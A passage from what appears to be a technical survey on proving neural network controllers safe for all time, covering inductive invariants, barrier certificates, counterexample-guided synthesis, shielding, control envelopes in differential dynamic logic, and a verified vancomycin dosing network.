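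When a box leads to an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for a different action. Often no action can prevent the violation by then. At (1, 2), for example, the braking vehicle collides even at full braking. In that case, the tool goes back a step and looks for an action after which every possible next box still has a safe action. If there is none, it goes back another step. It also records a "losing set" of states from which it has established that no available action can prevent a violation, so later searches can avoid them.

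Repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver therefore searches for one controller that satisfies all the requirements and stays close to the original. ReachECO then resumes verification from the earliest step that the changes affect. The procedure always ends with either a proof or the answer "unknown". A proof may cover only a finite horizon if the computation reaches its step limit before a fixed point.

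In the cruise-control experiment, the state consists of the distance to the car in front and the relative speed, so no variable grows forever. The initial set covered about 96 percent of the states, up to a chosen maximum distance, in which the cars are getting closer but braking can still prevent a crash. Every run, across five separately trained controllers, reached a fixed point within the 200-step limit, so the repaired controllers are safe for all time.

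Knowing the losing set made the repair much faster. With a maximum distance of 30, verification and repair took 163 seconds on average without a losing set, 29 seconds when the tool built one during the run, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set from the start. With a maximum distance of 100, a search that considered only full braking as a repair took 19 seconds without knowing the losing set in advance. Kresse and colleagues also retrained the original controllers for another 200,000 steps with an existing method, but none became fully safe even in simulation.

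ReachECO also proved three controllers safe for a version of the spacecraft docking task that the tools in the 2025 competition failed to solve. It started from a larger initial region than the competition's and took more than 850 steps and between 15 and 65 minutes per controller. One controller needed no repair, another needed changes in 5 cells and the third needed changes in 3,309. The controllers differ from the competition's, so this result does not solve its benchmark. The proof also assumes that a spacecraft stays safe once it has docked.

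In a third experiment, with a car that steers around obstacles, the original controller had no violation in 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible one at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and then proved the new controller safe. Simulated runs almost never visit some of the repaired regions, so it is unclear whether the repair fixed rare failures or only removed false alarms caused by over-approximation. Kresse and colleagues also note that all their systems have few state variables, and that they had to derive bounds on the plant's motion separately for each system.

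### A box in different coordinates

A certifying authority may have to judge a controller it is not allowed to change. For this case, *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) keeps the controller and the shape of the candidate fixed and changes the coordinates.

The braking vehicle shows why this can work. Replace the distance d by the margin w = d − v(v + 1)/2, which is the distance that would remain after the vehicle stops. Braking by one unit leaves the margin unchanged, because

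w′ = (d − v) − (v − 1)v/2 = d − v(v + 1)/2 = w.

The box with w from 0 to 2 and v from 0 to 4 is therefore inductive, and every state in it is safe. No single box in d and v can prove the vehicle safe.

Song and colleagues learn the new coordinates with an invertible neural network, which maps states to them and back without losing information. They fix a cube in the new coordinates, sample states from it and run the loop for three steps. Training penalises the network whenever a run comes too close to leaving the cube. Some samples lie on the cube's boundary, and an adversarial search finds others that produce the largest violations. After training, α,β-CROWN checks that one step from anywhere in the cube ends inside it.

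The method found an invariant for all 45 controllers tested: 20 for a pendulum, 20 for a cart-pole and 5 for an aircraft with six state variables. The alternative method found none, but it was designed to adjust the controller and the invariant together, and in this comparison the controller had to stay fixed.

Finding an invariant set is easier than proving a given system safe, because the set need not contain every state the system will start in. The pendulum sets had 52 to 73 percent of the volume experts had asked for, while the aircraft sets had only about 0.02 percent. Such a small set guarantees safety for very few starting states. The check also applies only at the moments when the controller acts, so a full proof needs a separate bound on the motion between those moments.

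### When the network models the plant

Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, consider a loop in which the neural network describes the plant, or the part of its behaviour that the physical equations leave out, and the control input u is free. A set S is *controlled invariant* if, for every state in S, some allowed u leads to a next state in S. Verifying a given controller instead requires showing that the action it takes keeps the state in S.

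Ye and colleagues approximate the largest controlled invariant set, which contains every state from which it is possible to stay within the limits forever. The computation starts with all allowed states and shrinks this set by repeatedly removing states from which no control leads back into it. It stops when no such states remain.

Suppose the braking vehicle can choose at each step whether to brake or keep its speed, and the allowed states have d ≥ 0 and speeds from 0 to 4. The first round removes the states with d < v, because the next step from any of them causes a collision. The next three rounds remove the states with d < 2v − 1, d < 3v − 3 and d < 4v − 6, and the fifth removes nothing. The remaining set is d ≥ v(v + 1)/2, the largest safe set for these speeds. It has no upper limit on d, whereas the set grown from the initial states stopped at d = 12.

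The tool keeps a box of states if a single control sends the whole box into the current set, and otherwise cuts the box in half, down to a minimum size. Its bounds on the next state are linear in the control u, so whether a control works can change only where one of these bounds crosses the edge of a box. These crossings divide the infinitely many controls into finitely many regions, and testing one control per region is enough. The minimum box size guarantees that the computation ends. A second computation finds states that certainly lie outside the largest set, and states in neither result remain undecided.

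Computing the inner set took less than 4 seconds at the finest resolution for a lane-keeping task with a very small network. It took from 80 seconds to 34 minutes, depending on the resolution, for a vehicle moving through a flow described by a network with three layers of 256 neurons. Both tasks have only two state variables.

Each state in the computed set has a safe control, but a controller still has to choose one. The guarantee holds only for the learned model. If the real plant behaves slightly differently, a control that keeps the model inside the set may take the plant outside it. Ye and colleagues leave accounting for this uncertainty to future work.

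## Learning an invariant as a function of the state

The fixed-point methods store an invariant as a list of boxes, polyhedra or groups of states. A barrier certificate instead describes it with a function B that assigns a number to every state. The invariant is the set of states where B ≤ 0. Finding an invariant then means finding the coefficients of B if it is a polynomial, or its weights if it is a neural network, so optimisation and machine learning can do much of the search.

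### Barrier certificates in discrete time

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, require three things of B:

1. B(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s.
2. B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
3. B(s′) ≤ B(s) for every transition from s to s′.

These conditions make the zero sublevel set of B, the set of states with B ≤ 0, an inductive invariant. It contains every initial state and no unsafe state. If s is in the set, then B(s′) ≤ B(s) ≤ 0, so s′ is in it too.

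For the braking vehicle, one choice of B is v(v + 1)/2 − d, the stopping distance minus the remaining distance. This equals −w, where w is the margin from the change of coordinates. Braking does not change w, so B stays the same at every step. B is 0 in all five states of the run from (10, 4) and positive in every unsafe state, because d is negative there.

The third condition is stricter than consecution. Consecution only requires that B(s′) ≤ 0 whenever B(s) ≤ 0, while the third condition requires that B never increase from one state to the next, even deep inside the invariant. Some functions that describe a valid invariant therefore fail it. However, the stricter condition makes the search easier because any weighted average of two functions that satisfy all three conditions also satisfies them, which lets Zhu and colleagues use efficient convex solvers. Functions that satisfy only consecution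 do not have this property.

### Barrier certificates in continuous time

Many plants follow a differential equation ẋ = f(x), where f includes the controller's action. These plants have no next state, but B changes along a run at a rate called the Lie derivative. It equals ∇B(x) · f(x), the dot product of the gradient of B and the velocity of the state.

Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, keep the conditions on initial and unsafe states but replace the third condition with a requirement that B's rate of change be negative wherever B(x) = 0. To see why this is enough, suppose a run starts with B ≤ 0 and reaches an unsafe state, where B > 0. B changes continuously, so there is a last moment before the unsafe state at which B = 0. B is positive between then and the unsafe state, so it cannot be falling at that moment, which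 contradicts the condition.

In continuous time, the check covers only the boundary of the invariant, because a run has to cross B = 0 to leave. A discrete-time run can jump over the boundary, so a discrete-time check has to cover the whole invariant.

The rate of change of B at the boundary must be strictly negative. For example, with ẋ = 1 and B = x³, the rate is zero at x = 0, but the state still moves from B < 0 to B > 0.

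### Counterexample-guided synthesis

A common way to find B is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, which computer scientists first developed for generating programs. It alternates between a learner, which proposes functions, and a verifier, which checks them:

1. Sample some states and compute their next states.
2. The learner chooses a B that satisfies the conditions on the samples.
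3. The verifier, usually an SMT solver, searches *all* states for a violation.
4. If it finds one, the violation joins the samples and the learner tries again. If there is none, B is a barrier certificate.

Suppose the learner must find p and q such that B = pv² + qv − d is a certificate for the braking vehicle. The initial state (10, 4) requires 16p + 4q ≤ 10. For a transition from speed v ≥ 1, the condition B′ ≤ B becomes (2v − 1)p + q ≥ v. The samples are the initial state and one transition from speed 1, and this transition requires p + q ≥ 1.

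| Round | Candidate B | Counterexample | New constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v − d | from (3, 2) to (1, 1), B rises from −1 to 0 | 3p + q ≥ 2 |
| 2 | 2v − d | from (6, 3) to (3, 2), B rises from 0 to 1 | 5p + q ≥ 3 |
| 3 | v²/2 + v/2 − d | none | |

After the second counterexample, the only solution left is p = q = ½, the certificate from above. One initial state and three transitions were enough to find a function that works for infinitely many states.

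If B is a neural network, the learner trains it with a loss that penalises violations on the samples. For example, each initial state s in the samples adds the term ReLU(B(s) + η) to the loss, and this term is zero when B(s) ≤ −η. The small margin η makes the condition more likely to hold between samples as well. However, *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that only formal verification can establish the conditions for the whole state space.

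The learner can therefore use any heuristic without making the proof unsound. But the loop may never finish, and if it fails, the system may still be safe. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) finds it surprising that such an imprecise learner works well with a formal verifier, and sees an acute need for methods that scale.

### Proving a simpler program and using it as a shield

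Zhu and colleagues found that the network verifiers available in 2019 could not prove a neural controller safe for all time when the plant was complex. They therefore proved a simpler controller safe and used it to supervise the network.

The simpler controller is a short program that imitates the network. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, one such program computes the action −12.05η − 5.87ω. A random search tunes the two coefficients to keep the program's actions close to the network's in simulation, and it heavily penalizes unsafe states.

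The user also supplies a sketch of the invariant, a polynomial with unknown coefficients. In practice, the user only chooses its maximum degree. With degree 4 and two state variables, the sketch has 15 terms, from η⁴ and η³ω down to a constant. The solver looks for coefficients that satisfy the three barrier conditions. It uses sum-of-squares programming, which shows that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares.

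When one program can't be proved safe from every initial state, the tool picks an initial state that no proof covers yet and keeps halving the region around it until it finds a program and an invariant for that region. It then moves on to another uncovered state. In this version of CEGIS, a counterexample is an uncovered initial state rather than a violation of B. The result is a branching program that applies one formula inside the first invariant, another inside the second, and so on. The union of these invariants is inductive for the whole program.

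At runtime, the program and its invariant act as a shield. Before each step, the shield predicts the state the network's action would lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, the shield allows the action; otherwise, it substitutes the program's action.

Suppose a different network drives our vehicle and its action is to keep the current speed, while the verified program always brakes. At (10, 3), keeping the speed leads to (7, 3), which is inside the invariant because the stopping distance is 6, so the shield allows it. At (7, 3), keeping the speed would lead to (4, 3), which is outside, so the shield brakes instead and the vehicle moves to (4, 2), which is inside.

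Zhu and colleagues tested 15 systems with 2 to 18 state variables, simulating each 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. Finding the program and its invariant took between 41 seconds and 20 minutes. The pendulum's network failed 60 times without the shield and never with it, and the shield intervened 65 times. The network for an oscillator with 18 state variables failed 371 times without the shield. The shield replaced 93,703 of that network's actions, nearly 2 percent of the total, which added 21 percent to the running time.

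Whether the method works can depend on the degree of the invariant. For the pendulum, the tool found no invariant of degree 2 within two hours but verified one of degree 4 in 23 seconds. For a platoon of eight cars with 16 state variables, degree 2 took 173 seconds and degree 4 took 540, while degree 8 did not finish within the time limit.

*The proof shows that the network and shield are safe together, not that the network is safe alone.* As Zhu and colleagues note, the network may behave in ways that the program does not capture. The shield never had to intervene in simulations of seven of the 15 systems, but simulations don't prove that those networks would be safe without it. The proof also relies on a model that treats the rate of change as constant within each 0.01-second step, which can be a poor approximation when the dynamics are highly nonlinear.

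### When B is a neural network

To prove the original controller safe, we have to put the controller network π into the barrier conditions. Sum-of-squares methods generally require every function in those conditions to be polynomial, and a ReLU network is not. Many researchers therefore represent B as a neural network too, which can take more complicated shapes than a low-degree polynomial.

This makes verification harder. Write g(x, π(x)) for the next state. In discrete time, the verifier has to show that

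B(g(x, π(x))) − B(x) ≤ 0,

which involves the controller once, the plant once and B twice. In continuous time, g is the velocity, and the verifier has to bound ∇B(x) · g(x, π(x)). This contains the gradient of B, whereas standard bound propagation covers only a network's outputs.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extend the method to gradients. They verify *control* barrier functions, which describe controlled invariant sets like those that Ye and colleagues compute. The usual sign convention is reversed, so the safe set is B ≥ 0. For a plant ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u with control u, the condition inside this set is

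∇B(x) · f(x) + max_u ∇B(x) · g(x)u + αB(x) ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. The last term allows B to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero.

By the chain rule, the gradient of a network is a product of matrices, one for each layer. Each matrix consists of the layer's weights multiplied by the slopes of its activation functions. Vertovec and colleagues bound these slopes by linear functions, but then they have to multiply the bounds together, and a product of two linear functions is not linear. They solve this with a standard trick, the McCormick relaxation. If p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

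pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀.

The right side is linear in p and q. The same trick works for the product of the gradient and the plant's dynamics, once a first-order Taylor expansion with a bounded error makes the dynamics linear.

The tool divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and checks the resulting linear condition on each. It also uses the opposite bounds to look for a definite violation. If the tool can neither prove nor refute the condition on a simplex, it cuts the simplex in half along its longest edge.

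Vertovec and colleagues compared their tool with dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear functions, on the same networks with tanh activations. They used a desktop computer with a 6-gigabyte graphics card.

| Neurons in the hidden layers of B | Regions examined | Vertovec and colleagues | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timeout |
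| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

The new tool proved all six functions valid, and it was more than 300 times faster than dReal in the two cases that dReal could finish. The network in the last row is no larger than the one in the first, but its proof needed about two thousand times as many regions, so network size is not the only source of difficulty.

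None of these benchmarks has a neural controller in the loop. Vertovec and colleagues note that bound propagation can also handle dynamics represented by a neural network, so the approach could in principle cover f(x) + g(x)π(x). The tool would then have to check the controller's action instead of the best available one.

### Letting B rise for a few steps

B may be hard to find because it must never rise from one step to the next. For example, suppose a heater is on at every other step, and the room warms by one degree when it is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The temperature T starts at 20 degrees with the heater on, and temperatures above 21 are unsafe. The obvious choice, B = T − 20, fails because it rises whenever the heater is on.

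Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, use conditions that allow such temporary increases. For a number of steps k and an allowance ε, they require that:

- B ≤ 0 in every initial state.
- B > (k − 1)ε in every unsafe state.
- One step raises B by at most ε, starting from any state with B ≤ (k − 1)ε.
- After k steps, B is no higher than it was before them, starting from any state with B ≤ 0.

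A run begins with B ≤ 0. During the next k − 1 steps, B can rise to at most (k − 1)ε, which is below its value in any unsafe state. At step k, B is again at most 0, and the same argument applies from there. The heater satisfies these conditions with k = 2 and ε = 1.

A larger k lets a simpler function serve as a certificate, but the relaxation does not make more systems provable in principle. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) states the standard result for a closely related definition, which is that for every k, including k = 1, a system is safe if and only if a k-inductive certificate exists. The heater also has an ordinary certificate, but it has to depend on the mode. It is T − 20 when the heater is on and T − 21 when it is off.

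Wooding and colleagues tested the idea on three systems with two state variables each, using k = 2 or 3. B was a network with a single hidden layer of 2 to 32 neurons, and the CEGIS loop took 2 to 8 rounds. In all three cases, the B they found violated the ordinary conditions and so needed the relaxation, though another function might have satisfied the ordinary conditions.

They also assume that the plant's equations are partly unknown. The user lists all the terms that might appear, such as x₁, x₂ and sin²(x₁), and the tool works out their coefficients from one recorded run. Seven samples were enough for a list of six terms. The proof holds for the real plant only if the list is complete and the measurements contain no noise.

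None of these tests includes a neural controller. If one were in the loop, the condition on k steps would contain k copies of the network, as the step case of k-induction does.

### Using order to reach thousands of variables

Alavi and colleagues certify much larger systems by requiring them to be monotone, meaning that if one state is at least as large as another in every variable, the same is true of their next states. The braking vehicle is monotone if we use −d instead of d, because a vehicle that is closer to the obstacle and faster than another will still be at least as close and as fast after the next step.

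In a monotone system, the worst successor of a box of states comes from the box's upper corner. If B is monotone too, a verifier can check the box by evaluating a few corners instead of bounding values over the whole box. Alavi and colleagues prove that if every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe, a monotone system is safe if and only if it has a monotone certificate, so requiring B to be monotone does not exclude any safe system.

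The method represents B as a network that is monotone by construction. Under mild assumptions about how the tool divides the state space, the number of simulator queries grows only linearly with the number of state variables. The method certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Other methods failed to converge or ran out of memory.

The benchmarks are models of traffic, power systems and biological processes, many of which are monotone because of their structure. Ordinary training does not ensure that a loop with a neural controller is monotone. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the embedding has more variables and can give loose bounds.

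### Training the controller and the invariant together

When the controller is fixed, training can respond to a counterexample only by changing B. If the controller can change too, training can remove the counterexample by changing the action in that state. A designer can also choose the invariant first and then train a controller to satisfy it.

Zhao and colleagues train the controller and B together as neural networks, with a loss that penalises violations of the continuous-time conditions. They then check the result with the SMT solver iSAT3. The controller has only 5 hidden neurons and B has only 10. Verification took 5 to 15 seconds for three systems with two state variables, but 22 and 101 minutes for two systems with three.

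Their experiments also show that a provably safe controller can still perform poorly. One task was to steer a car along a straight line without straying more than 5 units from it. The first verified controller kept the car within this limit but far from the line. Training with a larger safety margin helped, although the car still settled more than half a unit away. The car approached the line properly only after Zhao and colleagues added loss terms that reward coming to rest at the target.

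Harapanahalli and Coogan fix the invariant before training. In continuous time, a box is invariant if the state never moves outward on any of its faces. On the face where x₁ is largest, for example, x₁ must not increase. A network verifier bounds the velocity on each face, and the box is proved invariant if all the bounds have the right sign. An n-dimensional box has only 2n faces to check, whereas halving it along every dimension would produce 2ⁿ pieces.

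But some systems have no invariant box, whatever the controller does. For example, suppose x₁ is a position, x₂ its velocity and u the force, so that ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = u. In the box where both variables lie between −1 and 1, the state (1, 1) is at the edge and moving outward, and no force can change its velocity instantly. Harapanahalli and Coogan therefore use polytopes, which they treat as boxes with extra coordinates. In this example, adding x₁ + x₂ as a third coordinate, also between −1 and 1, cuts off the corner at (1, 1).

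With the controller u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, we can check the new region by hand:

- Where x₁ = 1, the third constraint forces x₂ ≤ 0, so x₁ is not increasing.
- Where x₂ = 1, x₁ lies between −1 and 0, so ẋ₂ = −2x₁ − 3 is at most −1.
- Where x₁ + x₂ = 1, the sum changes at the rate x₂ − 2x₁ − 3x₂ = −2(x₁ + x₂) = −2.

The three opposite faces work the same way by symmetry, so the region is invariant.

During training, every face with the wrong sign adds a penalty to the loss. Checking the signs takes so little computation that it can be done at every iteration, and training can stop as soon as they are all right, because the proof is then complete.

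For a segway with three state variables and 2 percent uncertainty in each physical parameter, training took 11 seconds, after 139 seconds of compilation. An earlier method, FI-ODE, took 2,758 seconds, but its invariant set had about a hundred times the volume. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect that FI-ODE's set is larger because FI-ODE can reshape it during training, while their own polytope stays fixed.

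They also trained one controller that all the vehicles in a platoon share, with disturbances of up to 10 percent in each vehicle's acceleration. Training took 7 seconds for 4 vehicles (8 state variables) and 17 minutes for 28 vehicles (56 state variables), plus up to 8 minutes of compilation. The loss in this experiment contained only the invariance condition, so the result is little evidence of how well the method scales when the controller also has to drive efficiently.

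*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) addresses the case where the environment changes but the controller has to stay the same. It takes a neural barrier certificate that was valid in the original environment and repairs it for the new conditions.

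## Taking the invariant from a proof about the plant

Engineers know how to keep many plants safe. For example, a vehicle will not hit an obstacle if it always has room to stop, whatever else its controller does. An expert can turn such knowledge into a proof that *any* controller meeting a certain condition keeps the plant safe for all time. A network verifier then only has to check whether a given network meets the condition, and nobody has to search for an invariant with the network in the loop.

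### The condition for the braking vehicle

Suppose the braking vehicle's controller may choose any whole number a ≥ −1 that does not make the speed negative. As before, the vehicle moves to d′ = d − v and v′ = v + a, and the invariant is v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v(v + 1)/2. The next state satisfies the invariant exactly when

d − v ≥ (v + a)(v + a + 1)/2.

At (10, 3), the left side is 7. The right side is 6 if the vehicle keeps its speed and 10 if it speeds up by one, so the condition allows a ≤ 0. At (6, 3), the left side is 3. The right side is 6 if the vehicle keeps its speed and 3 if it brakes, so the condition requires a ≤ −1.

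The original proof showed that the braking network's action meets the condition everywhere in the invariant. Any other controller that does the same therefore keeps the vehicle safe forever. To check a given network, the verifier searches for a state in the invariant where the network's action violates the condition. If no such state exists, the verifier returns UNSAT and the proof is complete.

The condition serves the same purpose as Zhou and Tripakis's bridge predicate, but it depends only on the plant and the invariant, so retraining the network does not change it.

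### Control envelopes in differential dynamic logic

Teuber and colleagues turned this idea into a general method called VerSAILLE. It starts from a proof in differential dynamic logic, or dL, a logic for systems that combine a program with continuous motion. In dL, a model is a small program that can assign values, choose values freely, test conditions, follow a differential equation for a while, branch and repeat. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of the program α. A safety claim has the form

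Init → [(ctrl; plant)*] Safe,

where the star stands for any number of repetitions. A person proves the claim with a loop invariant in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, even if the differential equation has no closed-form solution.

The program ctrl is usually a control envelope, which describes all the actions a controller may take rather than one particular choice. For the simplified car from the start, the envelope allows any velocity v with p + Tv > 0.

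Teuber and colleagues' main example is a cruise control behind a car that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between the cars, v the rate at which the gap changes (negative when it is closing) and a the rate at which v changes. Full braking means a = B, and the controller acts at least every T seconds. The invariant is

p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v².

Full braking needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop the gap from closing, so this is another stopping-distance condition. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows a different a only if

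2B(p + Tv + aT²/2) > (v + aT)²,

which means that after T seconds the new gap will still exceed the new stopping distance. A further clause covers cases where the gap is smallest between two decisions.

### From the envelope to a query about the network

A technique called ModelPlex translates the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the controller's action. VerSAILLE then checks whether any input satisfies the invariant but makes the network produce an output that violates this formula. If there is none, the network only takes actions that the envelope allows, and the safety proof applies to the network too. The user can limit the check to the range of values used in training, but the guarantee then doesn't cover runs that leave this range.

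The formula for cruise control contains squares and products, whereas standard network verifiers accept only linear constraints in a fixed logical form. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a verifier for ReLU networks, N3V (also called NCubeV), which works in four steps:

1. It adds piecewise linear upper and lower bounds to every polynomial constraint.
2. It divides the input space into regions with one linear query each, so that no region needs analysing twice.
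3. It passes the queries to an existing verifier, nnenum, which returns the regions where the network might violate the formula. These regions are small enough that the network is a single linear function (plus a constant) on each.
4. It replaces the network by that function and gives the exact polynomial formula to the SMT solver Z3, which discards false alarms caused by the bounds.

The braking network outputs a = −1 everywhere in the region v ≥ 1. Z3 would only have to check that d − v ≥ v(v − 1)/2 holds there, which doesn't involve any neurons.

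The last step makes the method complete, so it reports a violation exactly when there is one. The second step keeps the number of queries manageable. For one aircraft network, N3V generated about 19,000 queries, whereas naively expanding the formula could have produced 39 trillion combinations.

### What the checks found

The table also includes a later study by Prebet and colleagues, who used the same method for a car on a highway.

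| System | Hidden layers | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 4 × 64 | unsafe | 87 s |
| Cruise control, retrained | 4 × 64 | safe except at very small gaps | 124 s |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 6 × 45 | safe | 21 min |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 6 × 45 | safe | 17 min |
| Aircraft, after six other advisories | 6 × 45 | all six unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 h each |
| Zeppelin | not given | unsafe | 4.1 h |
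| Highway car, improved training | 2 × 16 | unsafe | 1.9 h |

**Cruise control.** The unsafe network chose a forbidden action for about 3 percent of inputs, and some of these actions led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues retrained it twice, starting about 13 percent of the training runs in the regions where N3V had found violations. Violations then remained only at gaps of at most 0.08, where an emergency brake has to take over.

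They also tried four reachability tools from the 2022 competition on 0.009 percent of the states. Only NNV proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to show safety for a tenth of a second. Six general-purpose solvers, including Z3 and dReal, could not decide the full query for either version of the network.

**Aircraft.** The networks advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and the previous advisory determines which network is used. Teuber and colleagues reused an envelope that other researchers had already proved for this task. A violation means that the aircraft can come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other even though a different advisory would have prevented it. In one example, the networks advise a climb and then a descent, which leads to a near collision six seconds later.

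The two positive results assume that the other aircraft flies level, and they leave out the advisory "clear of conflict". When the other aircraft could also climb or descend, N3V found violations for these two networks as well.

The Zeppelin controller steers around obstacles in gusty wind. It did not crash in 30,000 simulated steps, but N3V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The dangerous sequences of gusts are so rare in random wind that neither training nor simulation revealed the problem.

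In the highway example, the network chooses whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate behind another car, which may brake at full force at any time. An initial network crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulated runs behind a braking car. When Prebet and colleagues used the envelope as a shield, the same network never crashed. They then trained a smaller network behind cars that often brake suddenly. It didn't crash in 1,000 simulated runs, but N3V still found 11,059 regions with violations, and simulations started from those regions produced thousands of crashes.

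### Linear conditions and the Vehicle language

If the condition on the network is linear, an ordinary verifier can check it. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Vehicle*, where a network steers a car in a crosswind on a road 6 units wide. The wind speed shifts by at most 1 per step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The network reads the current measurement x and the previous one y, and outputs a change of sideways velocity, c. The condition is

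|c + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever |x| and |y| are at most 3.25.

We can check by hand that this is enough. Let p be the previous position and p′ the current one. With no steering and no change in the wind, the car would repeat its last movement and reach 2p′ − p. Steering adds c to this, and the wind adds at most 1. Sensor errors can make 2x − y differ from 2p′ − p by up to 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 units from the centre, so the car is still on the road.

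Daggitt and colleagues proved the induction over time in the proof assistant Agda and used Marabou to check the condition for a network with over 20,000 neurons. Their language, also called Vehicle, connects the two tools. The proof uses positions in metres, but the network's inputs are rescaled to numbers between 0 and 1. In a later paper also titled *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) call this mismatch the embedding gap. The user writes the condition once, in physical units, and the compiler translates it for training, the verifier and the proof assistant. Otherwise, the user would have to write three versions and check by hand that they agree.

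### Vancomycert

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may not cure the patient. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proves that a neural network choosing the doses never pushes the drug's concentration above a limit, C_safe. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons. Every 12 hours it reads the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose.

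The plant is a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single well-mixed volume. After an oral dose D, the concentration it contributes at time t is

C(D, t) = D · k_a / (V(k_a − k_e)) · (e^(−k_e·t) − e^(−k_a·t)),

where k_a is the absorption rate, k_e the elimination rate and V the volume. This contribution rises to a peak at t* = ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a − k_e) and then falls. Write m for the peak that one unit of the drug causes, so a dose D never contributes more than mD.

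The invariant is that the concentration c is at most C_safe whenever the network chooses a dose. The condition on the dose f is

c + m·f ≤ C_safe.

For example, if the limit is 20 and the concentration is 15, the new dose may add at most 5 at its peak. The exponentials appear only in m, which is constant for a given patient, so the condition is linear in c and f.

The proof requires the time between doses to be at least t*, so all earlier doses are past their peaks when the network chooses a new one. From that moment, their combined contribution can only fall below c, while the new dose adds at most m·f. The total therefore stays within the limit until the next decision, when the same argument applies again.

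Sirman and colleagues did this induction in the proof assistant Rocq for any function that meets the condition and never outputs a negative dose. Marabou checks that the actual network meets both requirements for all ages from 18 to 89, weights from 50 to 100 kilograms, and fixed ranges of the other inputs. Vehicle generates both the Marabou queries and the statements for Rocq. The Rocq proof covers all patients, but Marabou has to run again for each new set of patient constants.

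Two technical problems made the condition slightly stricter. The exponentials are generally irrational, so Marabou uses rational upper and lower bounds, which Rocq must confirm. Marabou also can't handle the strict inequality that results from negating "≤". The team therefore required a strict inequality up to 99 percent of the limit and, above that, a dose so small that the proof treats it as zero.

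The network passed these checks, but Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well it treats patients. A network that gave almost no drug would also pass. They chose the one-compartment model to keep the proof manageable, although more accurate models of vancomycin have several compartments. The theorem counts only the doses the controller gives. Drug already in the blood affects the first dose but is then left out of the total, though the same argument should cover it because its concentration only declines.

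### What the approach needs and what it rejects

An invariant such as 2Bp ≥ v² is short enough for an engineer to read and question. The proof about the plant also has to be done only once. Teuber and colleagues reused the same formulas for every cruise-control network, and the highway study used one envelope for both verification and shielding.

The approach requires an expert and a plant with a known safe strategy, such as full braking. The proof can take a lot of work. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* reports about 1,200 lines of Rocq for a medical controller. Polynomial conditions also limit the size of the network. The largest networks that N3V had verified with such conditions by 2024 had 270 neurons, compared with 20,000 in the crosswind example, which has a linear condition.

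A safe network can fail the check if the envelope is too strict. For example, an expert might base the braking vehicle's envelope on the simpler invariant d ≥ v², which full braking also preserves. At (9, 3), this envelope doesn't allow the vehicle to keep its speed, because the next state, (6, 3), violates d ≥ v². But the vehicle can still stop from (6, 3), so a network that waits one more step before braking may be safe.

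Like any inductiveness check, this one covers states that no run visits, so a safe network can fail it even with the most permissive envelope. For example, a network that brakes in every state on the run from (10, 4) but keeps its speed at (4, 2) is safe and still fails. The user then has to prove a smaller invariant or change the network. Changing the network can be slow. When Kresse and colleagues alternated N3V with retraining on cruise control, the process took 1,760 seconds on average, compared with 2 seconds for ReachECO with its circuit-based controllers and the same braking invariant.

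## Proving that something good eventually happens

A controller can pass every safety check without achieving its goal. The vancomycin network, for example, would keep the drug's concentration below the limit if it gave almost none. Ruling this out requires proving a liveness property, such as "the vehicle eventually stops" or "the spacecraft eventually docks".

An invariant alone can't prove that something good eventually happens. If we add a transition from every state of a system to itself, every inductive invariant remains inductive, because such a transition cannot leave a set. But the braking vehicle may now remain in the state (10, 4) forever, with its speed stuck at 4. The two systems have the same inductive invariants, yet only the original guarantees that the vehicle stops.

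A liveness proof therefore also needs evidence of progress. One can show that the system never runs for long without making progress, or find a quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches the goal.

### Lassos

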